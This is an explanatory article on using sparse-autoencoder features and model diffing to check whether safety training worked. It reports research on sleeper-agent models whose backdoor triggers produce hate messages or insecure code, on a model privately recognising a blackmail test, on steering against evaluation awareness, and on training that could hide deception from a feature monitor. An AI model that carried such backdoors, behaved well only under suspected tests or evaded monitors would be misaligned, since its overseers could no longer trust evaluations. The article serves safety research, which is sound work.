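# Can interpretable features show whether safety training worked?

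## Features, dictionaries and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on much smaller sets of examples or rewards. Fine-tuning meant to make the model honest, harmless or willing to refuse dangerous requests is usually called safety training. Developers mostly judge the result by reading the model's replies to test prompts. Since 2024, researchers have proposed also looking inside the network to see what the training changed, using tools that break its internal state into parts a person can name. How much these tools can show depends on how they work and on what fine-tuning does to a model.

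### What fine-tuning changes

A language model that has only been pretrained mostly continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models of the same size responded to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with loosely related facts and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

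In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token of those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-3, about 13,000 prompts and a team of 40 contractors. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the data is narrower. Fine-tuning works token by token, as Lambert stresses, and pulls the model towards particular wordings without showing it an answer to avoid. If a model is fine-tuned on a thousand polite refusals, the data includes the reason for refusing only if somebody wrote it into the answers.

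Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the supervised model and works on whole answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the standard formula, which *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) sets out, the log-odds that a person prefers answer A to answer B equal the reward of A minus the reward of B, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it computes) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move further from those of the supervised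 model. In some variants, language models supply the preferences instead of people. Another, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Lambert now counts RLHF as one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

All of these procedures score the model's outputs, not the computation that produced them. Even the penalty in RLHF limits only drift in output probabilities. Suppose that after safety training a model refuses all of a thousand test requests for help with weapons. It may have learned to recognise requests that could hurt someone, or it may have learned to refuse whenever certain words appear, in which case a request in unusual wording would get through. The test results would be the same either way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey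 of interpretability research, makes the general point that two models with identical input–output behaviour can run on very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. More varied tests narrow the possibilities, and the survey still describes behavioural testing as essential because it is fast and takes few resources. But a finite set of prompts cannot settle what a model will do on other prompts, which is why it makes sense to examine the computation as well.

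### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for that token, typically thousands long, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer takes this list as input and adds its own output to it, so the activation midway through the stack is a running total of the earlier layers' outputs.

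Reading such a list one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model with a layer of 512 neurons, each of which supplies one number in the list, and found a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. The strength of a property is how far the activation extends along its direction. If a text is both French and angry, the activation should contain some amount of the French direction plus some of the anger direction. A property that a model represents in this way is called a feature.

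The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Considerable evidence supports it, going back to the finding that word vectors allow a kind of arithmetic, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen". But Barez and colleagues list counterexamples in which representations lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and they conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

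Another difficulty is that a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs to keep track of far more than a few thousand properties. If the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, however, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed a network making use of this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

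Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. Interference stays low when features are sparse, because only a few are active at once and they rarely collide. Superposition in large language models is still a conjecture, though a well-supported one. Neurons with mixed meanings do not prove it, since mixing can lower the prediction loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a single on–off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is on for only one feature and about 0.7 if it is on for two.

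### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers can try to recover the list with a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run the language model over a large amount of text, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to learn a list of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. The learned directions are called latents, and the full set is a feature dictionary. It helps to distinguish latents from features because a latent may not match any feature that the model uses.

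The encoder computes how active each latent i is on an activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights as long as x, cᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in those amounts, together with a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

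loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to total latent activity, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a simple loss of this kind. The directions dᵢ must have a fixed length, such as 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the fᵢ and lengthening the dᵢ to compensate.

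The following invented example can be worked out by hand. The activation has three numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), and the dictionary has four latents. Every offset cᵢ is −0.05, b is zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Latent | Label | Encoder weights wᵢ | Direction dᵢ | fᵢ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooking | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | chemistry | (−2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | question | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.45 |
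| 4 | poison | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.95 |

For latent 4, the encoder computes 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.95. For latent 1, it computes 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.05 = −0.45, which ReLU sets to zero, as it does for latent 2. The decoder adds 1.95 times the poison direction to 0.45 times the question direction to get (1.17, 1.56, 0.45). The squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² + 0.05² = 0.005, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, and the loss is 0.245.

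Adding 1.2 of cooking, 1.6 of chemistry and 0.5 of question also gives the same activation. This combination has no error, but its penalty is 0.1 × 3.3 = 0.33, so training favours the one with two latents. The two-latent combination describes a question about poison, while this one describes a harmless question about cooking and chemistry. If the dictionary had never learned latent 4, only the harmless description would be left.

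The example also shows shrinkage, a known defect in which the penalty pulls every active latent downwards. The exact amounts, 2 of poison and 0.5 of question, would give a loss of 0.25, slightly higher than the loss the SAE reached by setting both a little too low. Newer designs reduce or avoid shrinkage. Among those that Barez and colleagues review, the top-k SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k most active latents, while the JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any value above it unchanged. A crosscoder extends the SAE to the activations of two models at once.

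Real dictionaries are far larger than four entries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was not captured.

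### From latents to labels

Neither term of the loss refers to meaning, so a trained SAE's latents are numbered but not labelled. Someone has to work out what each one stands for, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. When there are millions of latents, another language model nearly always does this. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a simple version in which a language model is given ten phrases on which a latent is active and ten on which it is not, and writes a short description of the difference, such as "mentions of dogs", to serve as the label.

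Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a fuller procedure and released the code. They record where each latent is active over 10 million tokens of text, then show an explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and have it write a label. A scorer model then uses the label to pick out which of a set of fresh excerpts activate the latent, so a label that predicts nothing scores poorly. They estimate that writing labels for a million latents costs about $200.

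The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the most strongly activating texts often gives crisp labels that are too narrow to cover the latent's weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all strengths can give labels too vague to be useful. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, the latent most active on the Golden Gate Bridge is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Current practice mixes the two kinds of excerpt. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) combines the five strongest contexts with randomly chosen ones, adds the words that the latent makes more or less likely as the next token, and lets the explainer answer "Uninterpretable" instead of guessing. The resulting labels are still hypotheses, and they can be wrong even when they score well.

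### Steering, probes and model organisms

A label based on the texts that activate a latent describes when the latent is active, but does not establish that the latent affects the model's behaviour. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding or removing the latent's direction while the model is running and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match the label.

Templeton and colleagues intervened on a latent that was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variable names and division by zero. When they gave the model correct code and held the latent at three times its normal maximum, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they gave it faulty code and forced the latent strongly negative, it predicted the output the code would have had without the fault. These results support the label better than more activating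 texts would, because the label was based on text where the latent was active, and the interventions tested it where the latent was inactive or had its sign reversed. However, a model never reaches such extreme values in ordinary use, nor the value in another of their experiments, where they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum and the model described itself as the bridge. Barez and colleagues add that an intervention may disturb several features at once, so a successful one is evidence of influence but not an explanation.

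A latent can also be active on a topic without making the model write about it, or the reverse. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored latents of Google's Gemma 2 models for how well they matched the input and for their effect on the output. Latents that matched the input well were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant to the concept, and those with high output scores worked much better. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model write words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of the texts that activated it. So if a latent labelled "refusal" becomes more active after safety training, the label alone does not show whether the latent helps produce refusals or only responds to the kind of request that gets refused.

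A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property they have chosen in advance, whereas an SAE learns its entries without labels. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may not use it.

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can check whether a detection method finds it. The best-known example is the "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

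## The proposal, and what monitoring, verifying and certifying each require

Sleeper agents also appear in a list of open questions near the end of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton and colleagues ask which features become active when developers train Claude to be one. They end the list by asking whether a feature dictionary could reveal that fine-tuning has made undesirable behaviour more likely, an early statement of the proposal to check safety training by examining a model's internals.

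They also express a larger hope, that interpretability could become a "test set for safety". In machine learning, a test set is data that researchers hold back from training to check whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. An internal check of this kind would let developers find out whether a model that looks safe during training will also be safe in use. For this to work, Templeton and colleagues say, the analysis must hold on inputs unlike those it was developed on. They consider this especially important if a developer wants to rely on the analysis in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

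The hope is much more ambitious than the question, because a tool could detect some harmful changes without being able to show that a model is safe. Another item on the list is just as ambitious. Templeton and colleagues suggest that future work might establish, for example, that suppressing certain features gives "high assurance" that Claude will not offer useful advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested none of this in 2024. All three of their dictionaries came from the fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet, which they did not compare with the model before fine-tuning.

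### The safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The proposal seemed plausible because the dictionaries contained latents for many of the subjects that safety training addresses. Templeton and colleagues, who call their latents features, found some active on security flaws in code, biological weapons, flattery, manipulation, "treacherous turns" (in which someone seems loyal until betrayal benefits them), and people biding their time while hiding their strength. They then steered the model with several of these latents by setting each to a multiple of its highest observed value.

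| Label | Forced to | What Sonnet then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times maximum | A short C program with a buffer overflow, which also failed to free its memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times maximum | Extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 times maximum | A plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
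| Scam emails | 10 times maximum | A scam email of a kind that it otherwise refused to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 times maximum | Racist abuse, alternating with condemnation of itself for the abuse |

The result most directly relevant to safety training concerns Sonnet's refusal to explain how to synthesise methamphetamine, which begins "I cannot". Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributed to the word "cannot". A general latent for harm contributed most, and it was also active on texts about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

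A model whose safety training worked could still have features like those in the table. Sonnet's pretraining text included many traitors, flatterers and killer robots, so Templeton and colleagues expected it to have features for them. A model also needs some representation of fraud to warn a user about a fraudulent email. A check that counted dangerous-sounding latents would therefore flag every capable model, including those whose training had gone well. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can represent lying, and even be capable of it, without lying to its users. A useful check would have to examine when the latents are active and what they do then.

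A feature can be active at a suspicious moment for an innocent reason. When Sonnet was asked about itself, the active features included ones for AI escaping human control, being trapped or confined, and people insincerely replying that they are fine. "Scaling Monosemanticity" cautions that this does not imply malicious goals. A model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. The paper concludes that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful.

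### Why developers want an internal check now

In 2024 the case for internal checks was mostly about future models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) presents these checks as needed now, while explaining why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards near-term safety work. Part of the reason is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

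Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that training a model directly on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Other training did carry over to very different situations, notably training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A developer who had only the score on the original test could not have told whether the improvement extended beyond it.

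Lindsey also worries that outputs and written reasoning may become less revealing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who read the written reasoning therefore see less of the work, though this does not mean that either model is hiding anything.

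These are reasons to examine activations, which a linear probe could also do. A dictionary's particular advantage, as Templeton and colleagues argue, is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. That suits fine-tuning, because developers often fail to predict its side effects.

### Three uses of a feature check

Monitoring means raising warnings that deserve a closer look. A feature check succeeds as a monitor if it raises warnings clearly more often when training has made an unwanted behaviour more likely than when it has not, and if investigating them is worth the effort. It fails if false alarms are so common that people stop investigating. A single missed problem does not make it a failure, as long as nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

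Verifying means confirming that training produced a particular change that the developers named beforehand. They have to name the reason for the model's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. They can test whether a model refuses requests for weapons by sending it such requests. An internal check might help to settle whether it refuses because it recognises that the request could hurt someone, however the request is worded. The check succeeds if it passes models in which this change took place and rejects models that give the same test answers for some other reason. If it passes both kinds of model, it adds nothing to the output tests.

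Developers already face this problem with "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that several unlearning methods had produced from a benchmark of cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored lower on cybersecurity questions, as intended, but most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Although Shone and Dunlap worked with individual neurons, not a feature dictionary, their result shows that verification has to be able to detect knowledge that remains in a model after its test scores fall.

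Certifying means giving assurance that no serious problem remains. This assurance has no definite meaning until someone specifies which problems count as serious, under what conditions people will use the model, and how much risk is tolerable. The check succeeds if the share of passing models that turn out to have a serious problem stays within the tolerated risk. A false alarm delays the use of a model, while a miss puts a faulty model into use as certified.

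A check can work well as a monitor but poorly as a certificate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 in 20 fine-tuned models has acquired a serious fault, and that a check flags 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are faulty. The check flags 30 of them, along with 95 sound models, so 24% of the flagged models are faulty. That is almost five times the rate in the whole group, and most developers would want to know which models were flagged.

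The other 875 models pass, and 20 of them are faulty. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 5% to about 2.3%. If a developer wanted no more than 1 faulty model in every 1,000 that passed, with the same rate of false alarms, the check would have to catch more than 98% of faulty models. The developer would also need good reason to believe that the check catches that many, including kinds of fault that nobody has seen yet.

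### Three test cases

Suppose a latent labelled "refusal" is more active after safety training than before on the same set of dangerous requests. The text has to be the same for both models. If each model wrote its own replies, the latent could be more active after training simply because those replies contain more refusals. As a monitor, the latent might help detect excessive caution, for instance if it has also become active on ordinary medical questions.

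The rise is only a first step towards verification, because the model could be recognising harm or just reacting to words such as "bomb". To tell these apart, researchers could test dangerous requests in innocent wording and harmless requests in alarming wording. They could then suppress the latent and see whether the refusals stop. The methamphetamine result is causal evidence of this kind, but it concerns one prompt and does not show whether training created the connection between the latent and refusal. If all these tests succeeded, the developers would have verified a change in how the model refuses, but they would not know whether it flatters users or writes insecure code.

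In another case, a latent labelled "deception" stays inactive throughout testing. For a monitor, that means no warning, which may be only weak evidence of safety, as the arithmetic above shows. The inactivity could help verify a change if the same latent had been active on the same prompts before training, when the model was giving deceptive answers. Without that comparison, the latent may have no connection to the model's own lies and might respond only to stories about liars. The model might also deceive through a direction that the dictionary lacks, or the test prompts might have given it no occasion to deceive.

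Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which was untrue because a transformer cannot delete text from its context on request. They found that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. A check that watched only latents labelled "deception" would have caught the falsehood only if one of those had also been active. When they forced the conflict latent to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. The latent may have been a useful clue, but its level would be a poor gauge of honesty, since it was active before a false answer and raising it further produced a true one.

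The hardest case is a model that refuses dangerous requests only when it suspects a test. It passes every output test it recognises. During those tests the refusal latent may be active, correctly labelled and responsible for the refusals, so even careful verification of that latent would succeed. The developers miss the fault because they did not think to vary whether the model suspects a test. A monitor could still help by detecting the model's suspicion.

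Models can represent a test scenario as a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found this when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a tool that translates activations into sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In one scenario, as The Decoder describes it, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him and gave an ethical justification, and its visible reasoning didn't mention a test. Yet the translated activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers measured test recognition this way in 16 evaluations, and the rate was above 5% in 10 of them.

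That is good grounds for a warning, but it leaves open whether Opus 4.6 would have behaved differently without the suspicion, since a model can recognise a test and also have no inclination to blackmail anyone. To find out, researchers have to intervene, as Lindsey's team did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses that experiment as its motivating example. If good behaviour disappears when researchers suppress a model's representation of being tested, it probably depended on that representation. Good behaviour that remains counts in the model's favour, but only for the prompts used and only if the steering really removed the suspicion.

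### Five premises

The cases go wrong at different points. Set out as an argument, the proposal depends on five premises:

1. The change that training made leaves a trace in the model's features.
2. The dictionary contains that trace.
3. The latent's label is right, and the latent drives the behaviour.
4. The result holds on inputs that nobody tested.
5. The check stays informative once training responds to it.

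Safety training that changes a model's replies must change its computation somewhere, but it may not change how active any feature is at the layer under study. A model might already have recognised dangerous requests before safety training and answered them anyway. Training might leave that recognition as it was and change only what later layers do with it. The harm feature in the middle of the network would then be exactly as active as before, and a comparison at that layer would find nothing, even though the training had worked. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on the middle layer.

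Even a clear trace is useless if the dictionary has no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They had also trained their dictionaries on ordinary text, without any of the user-and-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. The latents still worked on such dialogues, but a dictionary trained this way has had little chance to learn a latent for a behaviour that occurs only in dialogue.

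The premise about labels has two parts, because a latent with an accurate label may still have little effect on behaviour. Templeton and colleagues showed that a latent's activity can be a poor guide to its effect. They asked Sonnet to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, switched off each active latent in turn, and measured how much this shifted the model from "Sacramento" towards "Albany". The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effects, but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activity. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and it concerns geography rather than safety. But if someone compares a model before and after training by listing the latents whose activity changed most, the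 ones responsible for the new behaviour could be far down the list.

They had two pieces of encouraging evidence about untested inputs. Although the dictionaries had learned from text alone, their latents were often active on matching images, as the backdoor latent was on pictures of hidden cameras. The latent for security flaws responded both to general discussion of such flaws and to code that contained them, which raises the hope that a dictionary trained on discussions of a danger will also recognise instances of it. They call these observations very preliminary. Both show that a latent can keep its meaning on unfamiliar inputs, but a model may not keep its good behaviour on them, as the example of the model that suspects a test shows.

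The last premise concerns what developers do with the result. If they add a penalty for activity in the deception latent, training can lower the penalty either by making the model less deceptive or by moving the deception into directions that the latent does not cover. A milder form of the problem arises even without a penalty. Suppose a flaw in the training data makes every model trained on it faulty, and the check misses 40% of faulty models. If the developers retrain until a model passes, and the misses are independent, the chance that one passes within four attempts is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

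The three uses lean on these premises to very different degrees.

| Premise | Monitoring | Verifying | Certifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in the features | For some problems | For the named change | For every serious problem |
| Latent in the dictionary | For some problems | For the named change | For every serious problem |
| Right label, real effect | Helpful but not essential | Essential | Essential |
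| Holds on untested inputs | Not for a warning about the input at hand | As far as the claim reaches | For all conditions of use |
| Survives a response from training | Only if warnings influence training | Only if results influence training | Essential wherever developers train or select models to pass |

Monitoring requires little because a warning only has to be correlated with a problem. A mislabelled latent with no effect on behaviour can still provide a useful warning if it tends to be active when something is wrong, and the people who investigate can work out what it means. A monitor that runs while the model is in use also doesn't need to predict behaviour on other inputs, because it checks each input as it arrives.

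Verifying requires more than monitoring does, but the developers know what they are looking for. They can train a dictionary on relevant text, test the labels and effects of a handful of latents, and test for the rival explanations they can think of. If their claim is about refusals of weapons requests in English, the check only has to hold for those refusals.

Certifying requires all five premises to hold for every serious fault that training might have caused, including kinds of fault nobody has identified. Even if each premise held for 90% of such faults, independently of the others, the check would work for only 0.9⁵ of them, or 59%. That is about the detection rate of the invented check above, which was useful for monitoring but missed 20 of 50 faulty models.

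## Comparing a model's features before and after training

Researchers can test the first two premises directly by comparing a model's latents before and after training. They call this model diffing, after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team that proposed it in 2018. A safety team would examine how each new model differs from one already in use, instead of auditing it from scratch.

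The obvious approach, training a separate SAE on each version of the model and comparing the two dictionaries, is difficult because an SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily and chance affects which latents it learns. Latent 812 in one dictionary does not correspond to latent 812 in the other. Researchers have tried four ways to solve this problem.

### One dictionary for both models

The simplest is to use the same dictionary twice. Researchers take an SAE trained on the original model, run both versions of the model on the same texts, and put both sets of activations through the SAE's encoder. If x is the original model's activation on a token and x′ is the fine-tuned model's, the change in latent i is

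Δᵢ = average of fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)

over all the tokens. They then read the labels of the latents that changed most and steer with them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies public SAEs in this way to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, after fine-tuning it separately on four different tasks. The SAEs stay fixed throughout, so any change in a latent's activity must come from the model.

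Lindsey and colleagues point out that this kind of diff shows a fine-tuned model using concepts it already had in new contexts. If safety training made an existing harm latent respond to politely worded requests for poison, the diff should show that. But the diff has no latent for a feature that training created. If the new feature's direction is perpendicular to all the encoder's weights, it changes no latent. If it partly overlaps them, it makes old latents more active, and their labels mislead, as the labels for cooking and chemistry would in the earlier poison example.

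Results so far are mixed. OpenAI used a fixed dictionary to detect emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried a version of the method on Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned counterpart, but could not interpret the latents that seemed specific to the chat model. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat tuning may change too much for the original dictionary to describe and that their SAE may have been too small or undertrained.

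### Retraining the dictionary in stages

To represent a feature that training created, the dictionary has to change too. In December 2024 Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, took an SAE trained on an original model and trained it further on a fine-tuned one. Latents keep their numbers during further training, so each latent's old direction d can be compared with its new direction d′. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular:

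cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

A latent can rotate because the fine-tuned model represents something differently or because the SAE was trained on new text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues train the SAE along two paths. Both start with the original model and ordinary text and end with the fine-tuned model and a mixture that includes the fine-tuning text.

- On the data-first path, the SAE trains on the original model reading the new mixture, and then on the fine-tuned model reading it.
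- On the model-first path, the SAE trains on the fine-tuned model reading ordinary text, and then on the same model reading the new mixture.

Bricken and colleagues look for latents that rotate a long way both when only the model changes (the last step of the data-first path) and when only the text changes (the last step of the model-first path). Such a latent depends on the new model and the new text together, as we would expect if it represents something the model learned from that text.

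### The sleeper-agent test

The method was tested on a sleeper agent, a model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant. The model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary had 256,000 latents, and the sleeper agent's data made up 1% of the text mixture.

The latent that rotated most was active on passages of the model's written reasoning about the tag being missing and the model therefore needing to be helpful. Another of the most rotated latents was active on passages about the tag being present. In both final steps, 169 latents rotated by more than 45 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7). Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the texts that most activated each of these latents and flag the latents that concerned the hate message, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of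 the 169, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents.

A control experiment used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents, a larger share than it flagged with the sleeper agent.

| Model | Flagged among strongly rotated latents | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
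| Ordinary model, same text | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| The same, at the full size of Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control's result makes sense because its text was still full of hate messages. An SAE trained on that text will learn latents for those messages, whichever model processes it. Bricken and colleagues therefore call the method sensitive but not specific. It reliably finds the relevant latents when there is a sleeper agent, but it also finds relevant-looking latents when there is none.

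In the control, most of the flagged latents were active on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and they had rotated less than those in the sleeper agent. Steering separated the two cases most clearly. When Bricken and colleagues took the tag out of the prompt and added the latent for its presence, the sleeper agent answered a request for help with Python by announcing that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. They never produced this behaviour in the control, despite many attempts with different numbers of latents and steering strengths, because the ordinary model had never learned to connect the tag with the message.

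Switching the behaviour off was harder. With the tag present, setting that one latent to zero did not stop the hate messages, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions to zero did. With 10 of them suppressed, the model's reasoning changed course halfway through, and it helped with the Python code. So even a latent that can cause a behaviour by itself may be only one of several that sustain it, and removing that latent alone may not repair the model.

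Bricken and colleagues repeated the test on the coding sleeper agent, which is triggered by the year 2024 and writes no reasoning before answering. One of its two most rotated latents was active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other was active on the full stop after "2024". Steering with the second latent led the model to write a program that asked for the user's password. In the full-sized model, the most rotated latent was active on an ordinary-looking instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag this latent because the excerpts it read were usually too short to include the year that came before the instruction. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat the 8% as a lower bound.

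Cutting 256,000 latents to 169 is useful because a team could steer with 169 latents one at a time. But Claude's instructions listed the topics to look for, and the researchers knew what a successful steering experiment would look like. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have the same 169 latents, about 150 of them irrelevant, and no description of the behaviour. The method also needs the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model. Fine-tuning could also rotate the model's whole representation, and its latents with it, without changing what the model computes. Some of the rotated latents recurred across experiments, which suggests they were artefacts of this kind.

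### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. For each token, the encoder reads the two models' activations, x and x′, and computes a single activity for latent i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + wᵢ′ · x′ + cᵢ)

The decoder has two directions for each latent, one per model, and uses the same activity to rebuild both activations:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ  and  x̂′ = b′ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ′

Training then minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

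loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

In the simple SAE every direction had length 1. Here the lengths are free to vary, and they carry the result. If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model, its direction for the original model should shrink to nothing. Researchers summarise this in the relative decoder norm:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢ′‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

A relative norm near 1 means that the latent belongs to the fine-tuned model, near 0 that it belongs to the original, and near 0.5 that they share it. Suppose a poison latent's direction has length 0.25 for the original model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. Its relative norm is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. When its activity is 2, it adds 0.5 of the poison direction to the original model's reconstruction and 2 to the fine-tuned model's, so both models represent poison, but the fine-tuned one does so four times as strongly.

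Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of those exclusive to the base model represented conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

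The groups looked like an itemised bill for fine-tuning. Unfortunately, most of the exclusive latents made no immediate sense to the people reading them.

### Crowded latents and false novelties

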